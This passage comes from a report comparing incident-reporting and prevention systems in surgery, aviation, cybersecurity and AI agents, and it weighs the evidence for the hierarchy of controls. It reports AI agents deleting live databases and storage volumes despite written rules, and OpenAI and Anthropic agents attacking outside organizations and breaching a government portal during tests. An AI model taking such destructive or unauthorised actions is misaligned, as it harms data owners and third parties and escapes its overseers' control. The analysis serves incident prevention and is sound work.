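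However, these studies provide almost no evidence about wrong-site surgery. At a rate of 0.09 per 10,000, there would be about two cases among all 215,711 Ontario operations and probably none in the eight-hospital study. Retained items are more common, but the expected number in Ontario would still be only about 14 in each period, and a fall from 14 to 7 could easily be due to chance. Checklists may well prevent infections and deaths, for example by reminding someone to give antibiotics, while doing little to prevent wrong-site surgery. They may also prevent many wrong-site operations, but no study was large enough to detect this.

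Kwaan, Studdert and colleagues (2006) addressed the Universal Protocol more directly in a smaller study, *Incidence, Patterns, and Prevention of Wrong-Site Surgery*. They reviewed the records of 13 wrong-site operations from insurance files and judged that the protocol, properly followed, might have prevented 8. This was a judgment made afterwards about very few cases, but it suggests that errors can persist both because people skip the check and because a correctly performed check can still fail when the paperwork it relies on is already wrong.

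### Ten investigations of weak barriers

HSIB's 2021 analysis of ten never events looked at why such checks fail. The cases included a wrong joint prosthesis, a wrong lens, a nerve block on the wrong side, a wrong tooth and a procedure meant for another patient. Seven of the investigations were complete and three were still under way. The investigators focused on the moment just before each error, when a barrier should have prevented it. In the joint replacement case, that barrier was the check staff make before choosing and inserting the prosthesis.

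The findings were sorted with a method called SEIPS, which looks at people, tasks, tools, the room, the organization and outside influences such as national policy. Seventeen themes came up repeatedly. One of the most common was that people under time pressure relied on mental shortcuts, especially when the information they needed was not clearly in view. For example, someone who expects a box to contain a left knee implant may glance at the label and read "left" when it says "right".

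HSIB judged that none of the barriers in these cases was strong or systemic, so the events were not wholly preventable. It recommended removing such events from the list and looking for better barriers.

The ten investigations covered seven of the 15 listed types, and those seven made up 477 of the 496 events in 2018–19. If NHS England had removed all seven from the list, the official number of never events would have fallen by 96 percent, but patients would have been no safer.

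The ten investigations covered only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same checks succeed or how those checks compare with stronger safeguards at other hospitals. HSIB's finding is best read as a description of what most hospitals relied on, which was people noticing errors. It closely matches the Californian improvement plans, though the two come from different countries and used different methods.

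### One national standard, many local versions

England had already tried to make these checks more uniform. In 2014, a national taskforce concluded that operating theatres needed more standardized practice, better education and more consistent ways of working. The national standards for invasive procedures that followed in 2015 set out only the key steps and left the details to each hospital.

Hospitals have good reasons to write local versions. An eye clinic and a heart unit do not need the same form, and staff may take more interest in a procedure they helped to write. But the hospitals could also vary steps that have no reason to differ. Suppose two people at one hospital count swabs aloud together before the wound is closed, while at another, one nurse counts alone as another nurse prepares the next case. Both hospitals can have a local standard and report that they have implemented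 the national one. A nurse who works at both has to remember which version each hospital uses.

Staff who move between workplaces are a concern. HSIB cites a 2018 review of the standards, which found that hospitals still needed to reduce risks where team members did not know one another, the equipment or the procedure. The review also called for staff to do safety checks because they understood why the checks mattered, "not because they have been mandated". Never events continued at a similar frequency. Later in 2018 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, also reported that never events were persisting and blamed the wider safety culture in health care.

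HSIB drew a narrower conclusion about the standards. It asked the Centre for Perioperative Care, which focuses on care before, during and after surgery, to standardize the safety-critical steps that all procedures share. Hospitals could adapt the rest.

The local standards also make the surveillance data harder to interpret. When a hospital has a never event after adopting the national standards, an outsider can't tell whether the national standards failed, the local version left out the important part, or the team didn't follow it. Each possibility needs a different remedy, but all three enter the national count as one more wrong-site operation.

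## Studies of mandatory reporting and shared registries

Governments make hospitals report serious errors partly so that other hospitals can avoid the same ones. For a report to prevent an accident somewhere else, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the event.
2. Someone reports it.
3. An investigator works out why it happened.
4. The investigator turns the explanation into a specific fix.
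5. Other organizations adopt the fix.
6. Someone checks that they did.

A specific fix for the invented veterinary clinic, whose tests emptied its appointment table, would be a test program that won't start when it has the live database's address. That would protect another clinic only if that clinic installed it and nobody later switched it off.

Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), and perfect reporting would raise this only to 33 percent. If only one organization in ten adopts a fix from outside, the chain works about 3 percent of the time, and perfect reporting raises that to 4 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why a law that improves only reporting may prevent few accidents.

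### Minnesota's long series

In 2003 Minnesota became the first US state to make hospitals report the events on the National Quality Forum's list. Hospitals and licensed surgical centers must also carry out a root cause analysis, an investigation of the factors that led to each event.

| Reporting year | Events reported |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 258 |
| 2014 | 308 |
| 2015 | 316 |
| 2021 | 508 |
| 2022 | 572 |
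| 2023 | 610 |
| 2024 | 624 |
| 2025 | 589 |

These totals are a poor measure of surgical events, since pressure ulcers made up half of the 2022 total, according to the Minnesota Department of Health. The totals also depend on which categories are on the state's list. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the state had added four categories in 2014, and these account for 31 of that year's 50 additional events.

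The surgical counts show no lasting decline. Reports of retained objects fell to 22 in 2015, which the Minnesota Department of Health called the lowest number in 12 years of reporting, but rose to 36 in 2022. They fell again in 2025, according to the department's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026).

Reported events can increase even when actual events decrease. If hospitals have 100 events and report 40 percent of them, the state counts 40. If they then have 80 events and report 60 percent, the state counts 48. The department may have had something like this in mind when it said that safety was improving despite a higher count, as FOX 9 reported in *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*. But if officials attribute every rise to better reporting and every fall to better care, no result could show that the law had failed.

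Deaths are harder to overlook than other events, so they offer a partial check on whether a rise in reported events reflects better reporting. In the categories Minnesota already tracked, events rose from 258 to 277 between 2013 and 2014 while deaths fell from 15 to 8. Better reporting would produce this pattern, but the fall in deaths could also be chance. The 2025 figures show the opposite pattern, with fewer events but more serious injuries. That comparison is uncertain because the state was changing its reporting calendar and the 2025 chartbook covers about 15 months.

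In 2025, after more than twenty years of mandatory root cause analysis, hospitals were still finding that staff had stopped doing checks properly. They traced wrong-site and wrong-procedure operations to "drift" in the time-out and to staff not confirming the side of the body. They often traced objects left inside patients to staff not following the counting procedure.

Some analyses also point to a fix hospitals could build into their systems. In 40 percent of the retained-object cases, the item was packing that staff had meant to remove later. A count at the end of the operation can't catch this, because the packing is supposed to be there. Hospitals listed missing removal orders as one cause, so a records system could create the order automatically and block discharge until someone completes it.

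Minnesota plans to spread such lessons mainly through committees, a two-day conference and work with hospitals on following best practices. A hospital can therefore report an event, analyze it correctly and find a good fix that no other hospital adopts. The series also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many events Minnesota would have had without the law.

### Refusing to pay for errors

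Payers have tried to strengthen the incentive to prevent errors. In late 2008, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain complications they had caused, including some infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Since January 2009, it has also refused to pay for the wrong operation or an operation on the wrong patient or body part.

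Wrong-site surgery is too rare for an ordinary before-and-after study to show whether the refusal to pay worked, so the best evidence comes from more common complications. In *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012) studied 398 hospitals and health systems. The policy made no visible difference to bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. These infections were falling by 4.8 percent a quarter before the change and by 4.7 percent a quarter afterward.

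*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015), a study of 1,381 hospitals, found a small benefit. The trend in two kinds of infection improved by about 10 percent, but the trends in pressure ulcers and in falls with injuries did not change. Waters and colleagues suggest that nonpayment helps most where hospitals already have a proven way to prevent the harm. If so, it would do little for wrong-site surgery, where the usual prevention is another check by the same busy team.

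The sums are also small, since a hospital with one wrong-site operation every 5 to 10 years loses only the fee for that operation, probably much less than it would pay to settle a lawsuit. Staff also have a reason not to admit the error if the penalty depends on their admission.

NHS contracts in England used to let the bodies that pay for care recover the cost of a procedure that ended in a never event, a serious incident considered preventable. A revised policy removed this option in January 2018 because financial sanctions reinforced a culture of blame. The list of never events changed at the same time, so comparing the counts before and after can't show whether the penalties had prevented errors or discouraged reports.

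### What England's consultation found

By 2024 NHS England was asking whether the never events framework should exist at all. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* reports 864 responses:

| Option | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Keep the framework unchanged | 8% |
| Abolish the framework and list | 18% |
| List only events with strong existing barriers | 26% |
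| Create a new definition and process | 48% |

Most respondents worked in health care and chose to take part, so these figures measure professional opinion, not the framework's effect. Support for a shorter list may also be weaker than the 26 percent figure suggests, because some of those who chose it wanted to keep their own specialty's events, such as surgical ones, which the shorter list would have dropped.

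Those who wanted no change mostly worried about losing public accountability. Some focus group members also said the framework helped them get money for equipment. Critics replied that hospitals had to investigate every never event in depth, even when they could have learned more from another problem, and that the label harmed the staff involved.

The consultation also drew on evidence that the events that became rarer had stronger controls, while those that depended on weaker controls stayed about as common. Hospitals had to report both groups under the same framework, so if listing and reporting were enough to reduce these events, both groups should have declined. The evidence is limited because the definitions changed repeatedly and much of the recent fall came from one event, connecting patients to air instead of oxygen. NHS England's patient safety director, Aidan Fowler, notes in *Evolving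 our approach to patient safety* that this event declined after national alerts in 2016 and 2021, and he attributes the decline to the barriers and not to the never event label alone.

HSIB's successor, HSSIB, now prefers to abolish the framework, arguing that even events with system-focused controls may not be wholly preventable. The Care Quality Commission prefers a new process, partly because health care depends on people in a way that more automated industries do not. Both bodies had earlier supported a shorter list.

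### Confidential reports and binding orders in aviation

Aviation separates learning about problems from ordering repairs. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, generally doesn't penalize someone for an unintentional violation if they report it to ASRS within ten days and meet certain other conditions.

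This protection makes people more willing to report mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common. The ASRS can alert the FAA and manufacturers to a hazard, but it cannot make an airline change anything.

The FAA can require operators to fix a safety problem by issuing an airworthiness directive, which describes the unsafe condition, identifies the affected aircraft, and states what operators must do and by when. Flying an aircraft that does not comply is illegal, and inspectors can check compliance in maintenance records.

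Even a binding order can fail to prevent a second accident if the fix it requires is weak, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 189 people. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. This fix relied on pilots recognizing the fault and following the procedure in time. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same system activated, killing 157 people. In November 2020, the FAA required new flight-control software before the 737 MAX could return to service.

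### A software catalogue with deadlines

The closest equivalent in software is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept since November 2021. CISA adds a software flaw only if the flaw has a standard identification number, attackers have used it, and there is a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Each entry states the action and a due date. The directive that created the catalogue required federal civilian agencies to meet these deadlines, and normally gave them two weeks for newly identified flaws. Private companies can read the list but don't have to follow it.

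*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, reports repair times across many organizations. The median was 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. Most of the organizations had no legal duty to meet a repair deadline, so deadlines do not explain the gap. Flaws enter the catalogue because attackers are using them, and publicity about the attacks would speed up repairs anyway.

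More informatively, Bitsight compared federal agencies, which must repair the flaws CISA lists, with organizations that have no such duty. The agencies were 56 percent more likely to meet CISA's deadlines, but they may also differ in staff or equipment, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. In CISA's own, more modest 2023 figures, agencies repaired listed flaws an average of 9 days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster when the affected system faced the internet.

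Deadlines therefore probably speed up repairs, but none of these figures shows how many break-ins they prevented. The main difference between KEV and a catalogue of incidents is what happens after publication:

| System | How events enter | Must others apply the fix? | Check on adoption elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's reporting law | Hospitals must report | No | None required |
| ASRS | Aviation staff volunteer reports | No | None |
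| Airworthiness directives | The FAA identifies an unsafe condition | Yes, by a deadline | Maintenance records and inspections |
| KEV | CISA finds evidence of attacks | Federal civilian agencies must, by a deadline | Agencies report their progress to CISA |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers collect public reports | No | None |

Some agent hazards would fit a list like KEV. Railway's old API, which deleted storage volumes immediately, would fit because it was a single product whose owner could fix it. The clinic's hazard would fit poorly. A scanner can identify an outdated program by its version number, but it can't easily detect that an address in a settings file belongs to a live database.

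### Which AI reporting laws are in force

In July 2025 only China and the EU had rules that made companies report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The position in December 2026 for the EU, California and New York is:

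| Rule | In force? | Who must report | Would an ordinary database deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Unlikely, though a permanent and costly loss might |
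| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | No |

#### The European rules

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the more detailed European rule. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. They must then investigate and take corrective action on their own system, and they must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could hide the cause. The rule doesn't require providers to tell other companies what to fix.

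Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that summer postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 73 therefore has little or nothing to apply to yet.

Even after those dates, the reporting requirement would miss most incidents like the one at PocketOS, because a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also sets a high bar for harm. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and the cost should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. That test suits a machine better than a database, which often has no purchase price. Under the draft, regulators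 should also consider whether the owner can restore the property, which would count against reporting the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

The guidance mentions lost records directly only under critical infrastructure. Losing patient data, civil registries or financial transactions can count as irreversible disruption if nobody can reliably restore them, but losing a car-rental database would not qualify. If a hospital's high-risk AI system destroyed patient records that, like those of PocketOS, seemed lost for about three days, the two-day deadline would arrive before anyone knew whether the records could be restored. Under the guidance, the provider should then send an initial report.

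The guidance also excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors. A vendor might cite that exclusion after an incident like the one at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev put two websites into one setup and allowed the destroy command to run.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also promise to track incidents and correct their causes throughout a model's life. A developer might have to report a permanent,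 expensive deletion as serious harm to property, but the draft guidance explicitly does not cover Article 55 reporting.

If the lost database held personal data, the EU's data protection law may require a report within 72 hours, because accidental destruction counts as a data breach. The report goes to a privacy regulator and doesn't have to say whether an AI agent caused the loss, so the regulator can learn of the deletion without learning anything about agents.

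#### What the AI Office has had to ask

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first large test of Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack, though similar incidents in future may fall outside the rule. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had also reached the internet during a test and attacked three organizations. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act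 Newsletter #115*). Officials had to ask for the number of incidents even though a reporting duty was already in force.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Fines may persuade companies to take more care, but they also make disclosure expensive. Aviation avoids part of this conflict by having NASA receive the confidential reports while the FAA issues the orders.

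#### The American state laws

California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Developers must report theft of a model or loss of control over it if it kills or injures someone. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If no harm occurs, they must report only a model that deceives them to escape controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. They usually have 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but will give developers 72 hours.

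California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If a large attack on another company falls below the threshold, an accidentally deleted booking database would too. After the state's decision, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

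Some threshold makes sense because nobody can investigate every incident in depth. Fowler puts the number of patient-safety incidents reported in England at about three million a year, or more than 8,000 a day. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to choose how to sort incident reports. Regulators could require full investigations only for severe events and accept short, confidential reports of the rest. California and New York set their thresholds at catastrophic events, which leaves out the small accidents that other companies could learn from with the least harm.

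### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). An ordinary company could learn more from these public cases than from a confidential report to a regulator. But most of the cases dated from May or June, so a company using similar agents over the summer might have had the same problems before OpenAI published them.

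In June an OpenAI agent breached an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September, according to the Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

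The three months could reflect slow detection, slow notification or both, and each needs a different remedy. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not speed up detection. It could speed up notification, but the European deadlines apply to reports to regulators. A separate duty to warn the victim immediately would let the owner of a breached system look for damage and close the security gap, even if a full analysis took months.

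### What a registry can contribute

The best argument for registries is that they supply material for tests. Wang and colleagues could build their 108 tests only because people had published accounts of earlier incidents. Kumar and colleagues are using their registry to suggest scenarios for testing agents. They also compared it with the InjecAgent security tests, which covered only three of the registry's 12 kinds of product or component. Developers can use such comparisons to find gaps in their tests.

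Registries also give developers names for the mechanisms behind incidents. A developer can learn which setting to inspect from "the tests shared a database with the live site", but not from "an agent deleted a database". General AI incident databases often describe mechanisms only in the text of a report or make the field for them optional, so a search for one mechanism can miss relevant cases.

This use doesn't require a complete count, because one well-described incident is enough to build a test. But vendors don't have to run the test. A record in the Agent Incident Registry doesn't require any vendor, host or customer to act, whereas a KEV entry requires every federal civilian agency that uses the product to take a specified action by a set date. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that registries can also do harm by spreading disputed claims or helping attackers find methods that work.

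Existing records are weakest on the details that would be most useful for prevention. In the Agent Incident Registry, the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, and data on its authority and whether anyone could reverse the action are too sparse to analyze. Public sources seldom give these facts, so better labeling can't supply them. The companies involved would have to disclose them.

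### What a useful record contains

A record for PocketOS could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging |
| Agent and model | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Hazard | A token for the whole hosting account lay in an unrelated file |
| Harmful step | One API request to delete a storage volume |
| Existing controls | Written rules did not stop the request; the 48-hour undo covered the dashboard but not this API |
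| Recovery | Railway recovered the data from off-site copies by 27 April |
| Specific fix | Delay every deletion, whichever route the request takes |
| Owner of the fix | Railway |
| Test of the fix | Delete a scratch volume through the API, then restore it |
| Deadline | None |

Case reports can fill in most of the rows down to recovery. The last four rows are closer to the contents of a KEV entry or an airworthiness directive, and they add a task that someone can complete to the description. The test matters because Yan found controls that appeared active but did not work. The company should also report the number of comparable sessions, if it can, so readers can calculate a rate.

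PocketOS needs a second entry for the token itself. Railway could make narrow permissions the easiest choice for new tokens, but existing tokens would keep their permissions until someone replaced them. Railway could find those tokens in its own system and set a date for replacing them, but each customer would have to search their own computers for copies left in forgotten files.

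## Studies that question the ranking of safety measures

After an incident, safety engineers usually advise choosing the fix that ranks highest in the hierarchy of controls. This advice rests on the three assumptions that Liberati and colleagues identified: removing the hazard works best, measures are stronger the less they depend on fallible people, and stronger measures are usually harder to introduce.

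### What organizations choose after incidents

Hospitals mostly choose measures from the bottom of the ranking, even in good conditions. The four British hospital teams that Liberati and colleagues studied were trained in safety methods, had time set aside for the work, and were looking for hazards before an accident forced them to. Even so, 35 of their 42 measures were administrative, including a trolley of equipment for treating sepsis and a monthly poster naming the best performers. Six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. An earlier review of root cause analyses, which Liberati and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern after accidents, with 78 percent of measures administrative and 3.3 percent eliminating the hazard.

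*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one large American hospital. In 196 of them, the team doing the analysis proposed no fix. The other 106 produced 499 proposals according to the main text, or 731 according to the abstract. Training was the most common type, followed by changes to a process and reminders of existing policy. After staff left a sponge in one patient, the team judged the counting policy "effective as written", blamed human error and proposed re-emphasizing the policy at staff meetings.

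Retained objects kept occurring throughout the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues blame the weak fixes, but the counts alone can't establish that. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so it would have had four or five cases a year at the median American rate of 1.32 retained items per 10,000 operations. Its fixes may have prevented some cases but not all.

Better investigations don't necessarily lead to stronger fixes. England has been replacing root cause analysis with investigations of how the parts of a system interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The newer reports scored higher for quality (1.73 against 1.09 out of 2) and contained more than twice as many recommendations, but 89 percent of these were administrative, compared with 82 percent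 in the older reports. One administrative recommendation was "Professionals should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". The sample is too small to show that the new method weakens fixes, and the two sets covered different kinds of incident.

Three larger or broader studies also found few strong recommendations. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,579 recommendations from ten studies, including the one by Kellogg and colleagues. Of these, 1,257 were for training and 16 were for engineering controls or forcing functions. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded recommendations from 300 Australian investigations of serious harm. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 recommendations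 by HSIB, the English body that had criticized hospitals' weak barriers, and rated none of them strong, including the four about wrong-site surgery.

| Study | Recommendations graded | Scale | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberati and colleagues | 42 | NIOSH | 83% | 14% | 2% |
| Challinor and colleagues, older method | 57 | NIOSH | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Challinor and colleagues, newer method | 136 | NIOSH | 89% | 10% | 1% |
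| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 | Veterans Affairs | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 | Veterans Affairs | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 | Veterans Affairs | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The two scales can rate the same fix differently. A revised policy is weak on the NIOSH scale, because it is an administrative control, but medium on the US Department of Veterans Affairs scale. More than a third of the medium ratings in Australia were for reviewing or improving existing policies and guidelines, so the Australian fixes were probably not much stronger than the British ones.

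Not knowing the ranking doesn't seem to be the main problem. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (Fray, Jun and Hignett, 2026) examined 180 case studies by English patient-safety specialists whose course encouraged them to use the ranking. The specialists still proposed administrative changes more than anything else, though they were early in their training.

Money and politics partly explain the weak recommendations. National investigators in England told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations after the organizations that would have to act on them called them unachievable. Those organizations complained that the recommendations came without a business case. National bodies also work mainly through policy and guidance, so some of HSIB's weak recommendations may have been meant to prompt stronger action in hospitals.

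### Three objections to the ranking

Liberati and colleagues accept that most hospital measures rank low, but they doubt that a low rank predicts failure. They object that broad categories hide differences in quality. For example, "training" covers both a lecture and a team's rehearsal of an emergency. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found no clear effect from one-way teaching. It found limited evidence that counseling, which involves more discussion, roughly halved injuries after one to three years.

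The Veterans Affairs scale partly addresses this objection, because it rates simulation training with regular refreshers above ordinary training. It also rates "tangible involvement by leadership" as strong, although such involvement isn't a physical barrier.

Liberati and colleagues also object that the ranking does not account for how well a measure fits its hazard. *Our first review*, a study of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, caused partly by unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. *Our first review* argues that they should have found out how the communication failed and improved that step. Both remedies are administrative, so the hierarchy ranks them equally, although only the second addresses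 the cause.

A high-ranking measure can also fail to address the hazard. Suppose the clinic gives its agent a database account that cannot delete tables. This is an engineering control, but it won't stop tests that delete every row in the appointment table. An instruction to check the database address before running any tests ranks lower, yet it might prevent the loss.

Research on hospital falls appears to reverse the ranking. Fray and colleagues cite a review in which educating patients and staff reduced falls, while bed alarms, chair alarms and wearable sensors had no significant effect. However, this result is weaker evidence against engineering controls than it first seems, because these devices are equipment that works as a warning and prevent a fall only if a nurse arrives in time.

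The remaining objection is that the ranking ignores whether anyone will adopt a measure. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a medical center that bought mobile lifts to spare staff from lifting patients by hand. Few staff used them, and the injury rate did not change. Three long-term care homes that installed ceiling lifts had 44 percent fewer injuries over four years. Staff in *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* described "gold standard" recommendations that were impractical on the wards.

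Liberati and colleagues would prefer a list of strategies with no fixed order, from which a team picks the one that suits its hazard and workplace. They think the hierarchy has some use as a set of brainstorming prompts. One study they cite found that such prompts helped people think of more, and more varied, options.

### The reply from workplace accidents

The ranking could still be useful if higher-ranked measures usually work better. Lea and colleagues note that hospitals use such hierarchies with "minimal empirical evidence", so the best test comes from other workplaces. Dyreborg and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2015 and conclude that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other approaches.

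These studies report many results as odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with the measure. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.28 means about 72 percent fewer. If the 95 percent confidence interval includes 1, the measure may have had no effect. Two of the estimates below come from controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change in a group that got the measure with the change in a group that did not.

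| Measure and follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Strong, for a moderate effect |
| Engineering, up to 1 year | One randomized trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | Rated together with the row above |
| Teaching, up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Limited, for no effect |
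| Counseling, 1 to 3 years | Randomized trial | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | Limited, for a strong effect |
| Administrative controls | Two studies | No estimate | Insufficient |

The 0.28 is less reliable than it appears. It combines a study of a safer box cutter, which had a ratio of 0.51, with a study of better containers for used needles. The containers reduced container-related injuries by about 82 percent, but reduced all injuries from sharp objects by only 15 percent, a ratio of 0.85. The combined figure must use the result for container-related injuries, because combining 0.51 and 0.85 could not produce a figure as low as 0.28.

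The studies in the table also covered different injuries and workplaces, so they don't compare engineering with training directly. Two studies of loggers in West Virginia come closer. Companies that replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines had an odds ratio of 0.27 compared with the rest of the industry. A state program that combined eight hours of training with site visits and incentives had an odds ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.44 to 2.27). The contrast is large, though companies that could afford the machines may have been safer in other ways.

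Engineering controls worked best when workers didn't have to choose them. In two studies, hospitals introduced safer needle devices and removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell by 80 and 51 percent. At a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by 22 percent. These results support the assumption about human fallibility and show why adoption matters.

A strictly enforced rule can work very well too. One Norwegian workplace required metalworkers to wear eye protection and fired anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The measure combined a rule and protective equipment, the two lowest levels of the hierarchy. The study had no comparison group, but a 93 percent drop is hard to dismiss. It probably helped that supervisors can easily see whether someone is wearing goggles.

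The ranking is therefore a reasonable first guess when nobody has tested the options, but it is a poor reason to reject a well-designed rule that fits the hazard or to trust a device that people can ignore.

### Where common agent fixes belong

Almost every response to an agent incident involves software, so the level has to depend on what makes the measure work.

| Response | Level | What it depends on | How it can fail |
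|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | Administrative | The model follows the rule and recognizes when it applies | PocketOS's agent deleted a volume despite written rules |
| An approval step | Engineering for the agent, administrative for the reviewer | The reviewer understands the request | Grigorev let "terraform destroy" run |
| A restricted credential | Engineering | The limits cover the harmful action, and the agent cannot find a broader credential | Agents that could not drop a table deleted its rows |
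| No route to live data | Elimination | Nobody restores the connection or overlooks another one | Windows junctions led a cleanup script to live files |

*AGENTSAFE* (2025) gives a medical example of restricted credentials. A diagnostic agent has read-only access to health records, and its access keys work only for de-identified data sets and approved medical references. Even if the agent badly misunderstands its task, it cannot use that access to alter a patient's record. It could still suggest the wrong diagnosis, which would need a different safeguard.

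Recent design guides for agents broadly follow the hierarchy. *AI-GRACE* (2026) recommends that, where feasible, software should enforce the most important prohibitions without relying on the agent's interpretation. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds that filtering an agent's actions usually can't make up for giving it too many powerful tools. These recommendations don't measure how many incidents each level prevents. *AI-GRACE* also warns that every added control brings delay, cost and new ways to fail.

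An approval step is hard to rank. Liberati and colleagues classified prescribing software that waits for a pharmacist as an engineering control, and an approval prompt similarly makes an agent wait for a person. But the prompt only guarantees that the person has a chance to prevent the harm.

Automatic guardrails can also be weaker than they look. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes a new guardrail rule after an incident to prevent a repeat. The agent itself judges whether the rule's condition applies, so the rule depends on the same reasoning that may have caused the incident. *AIR* acknowledges that this judgment can become less reliable on complex tasks and suggests passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but that won't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

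### Several levels in one session

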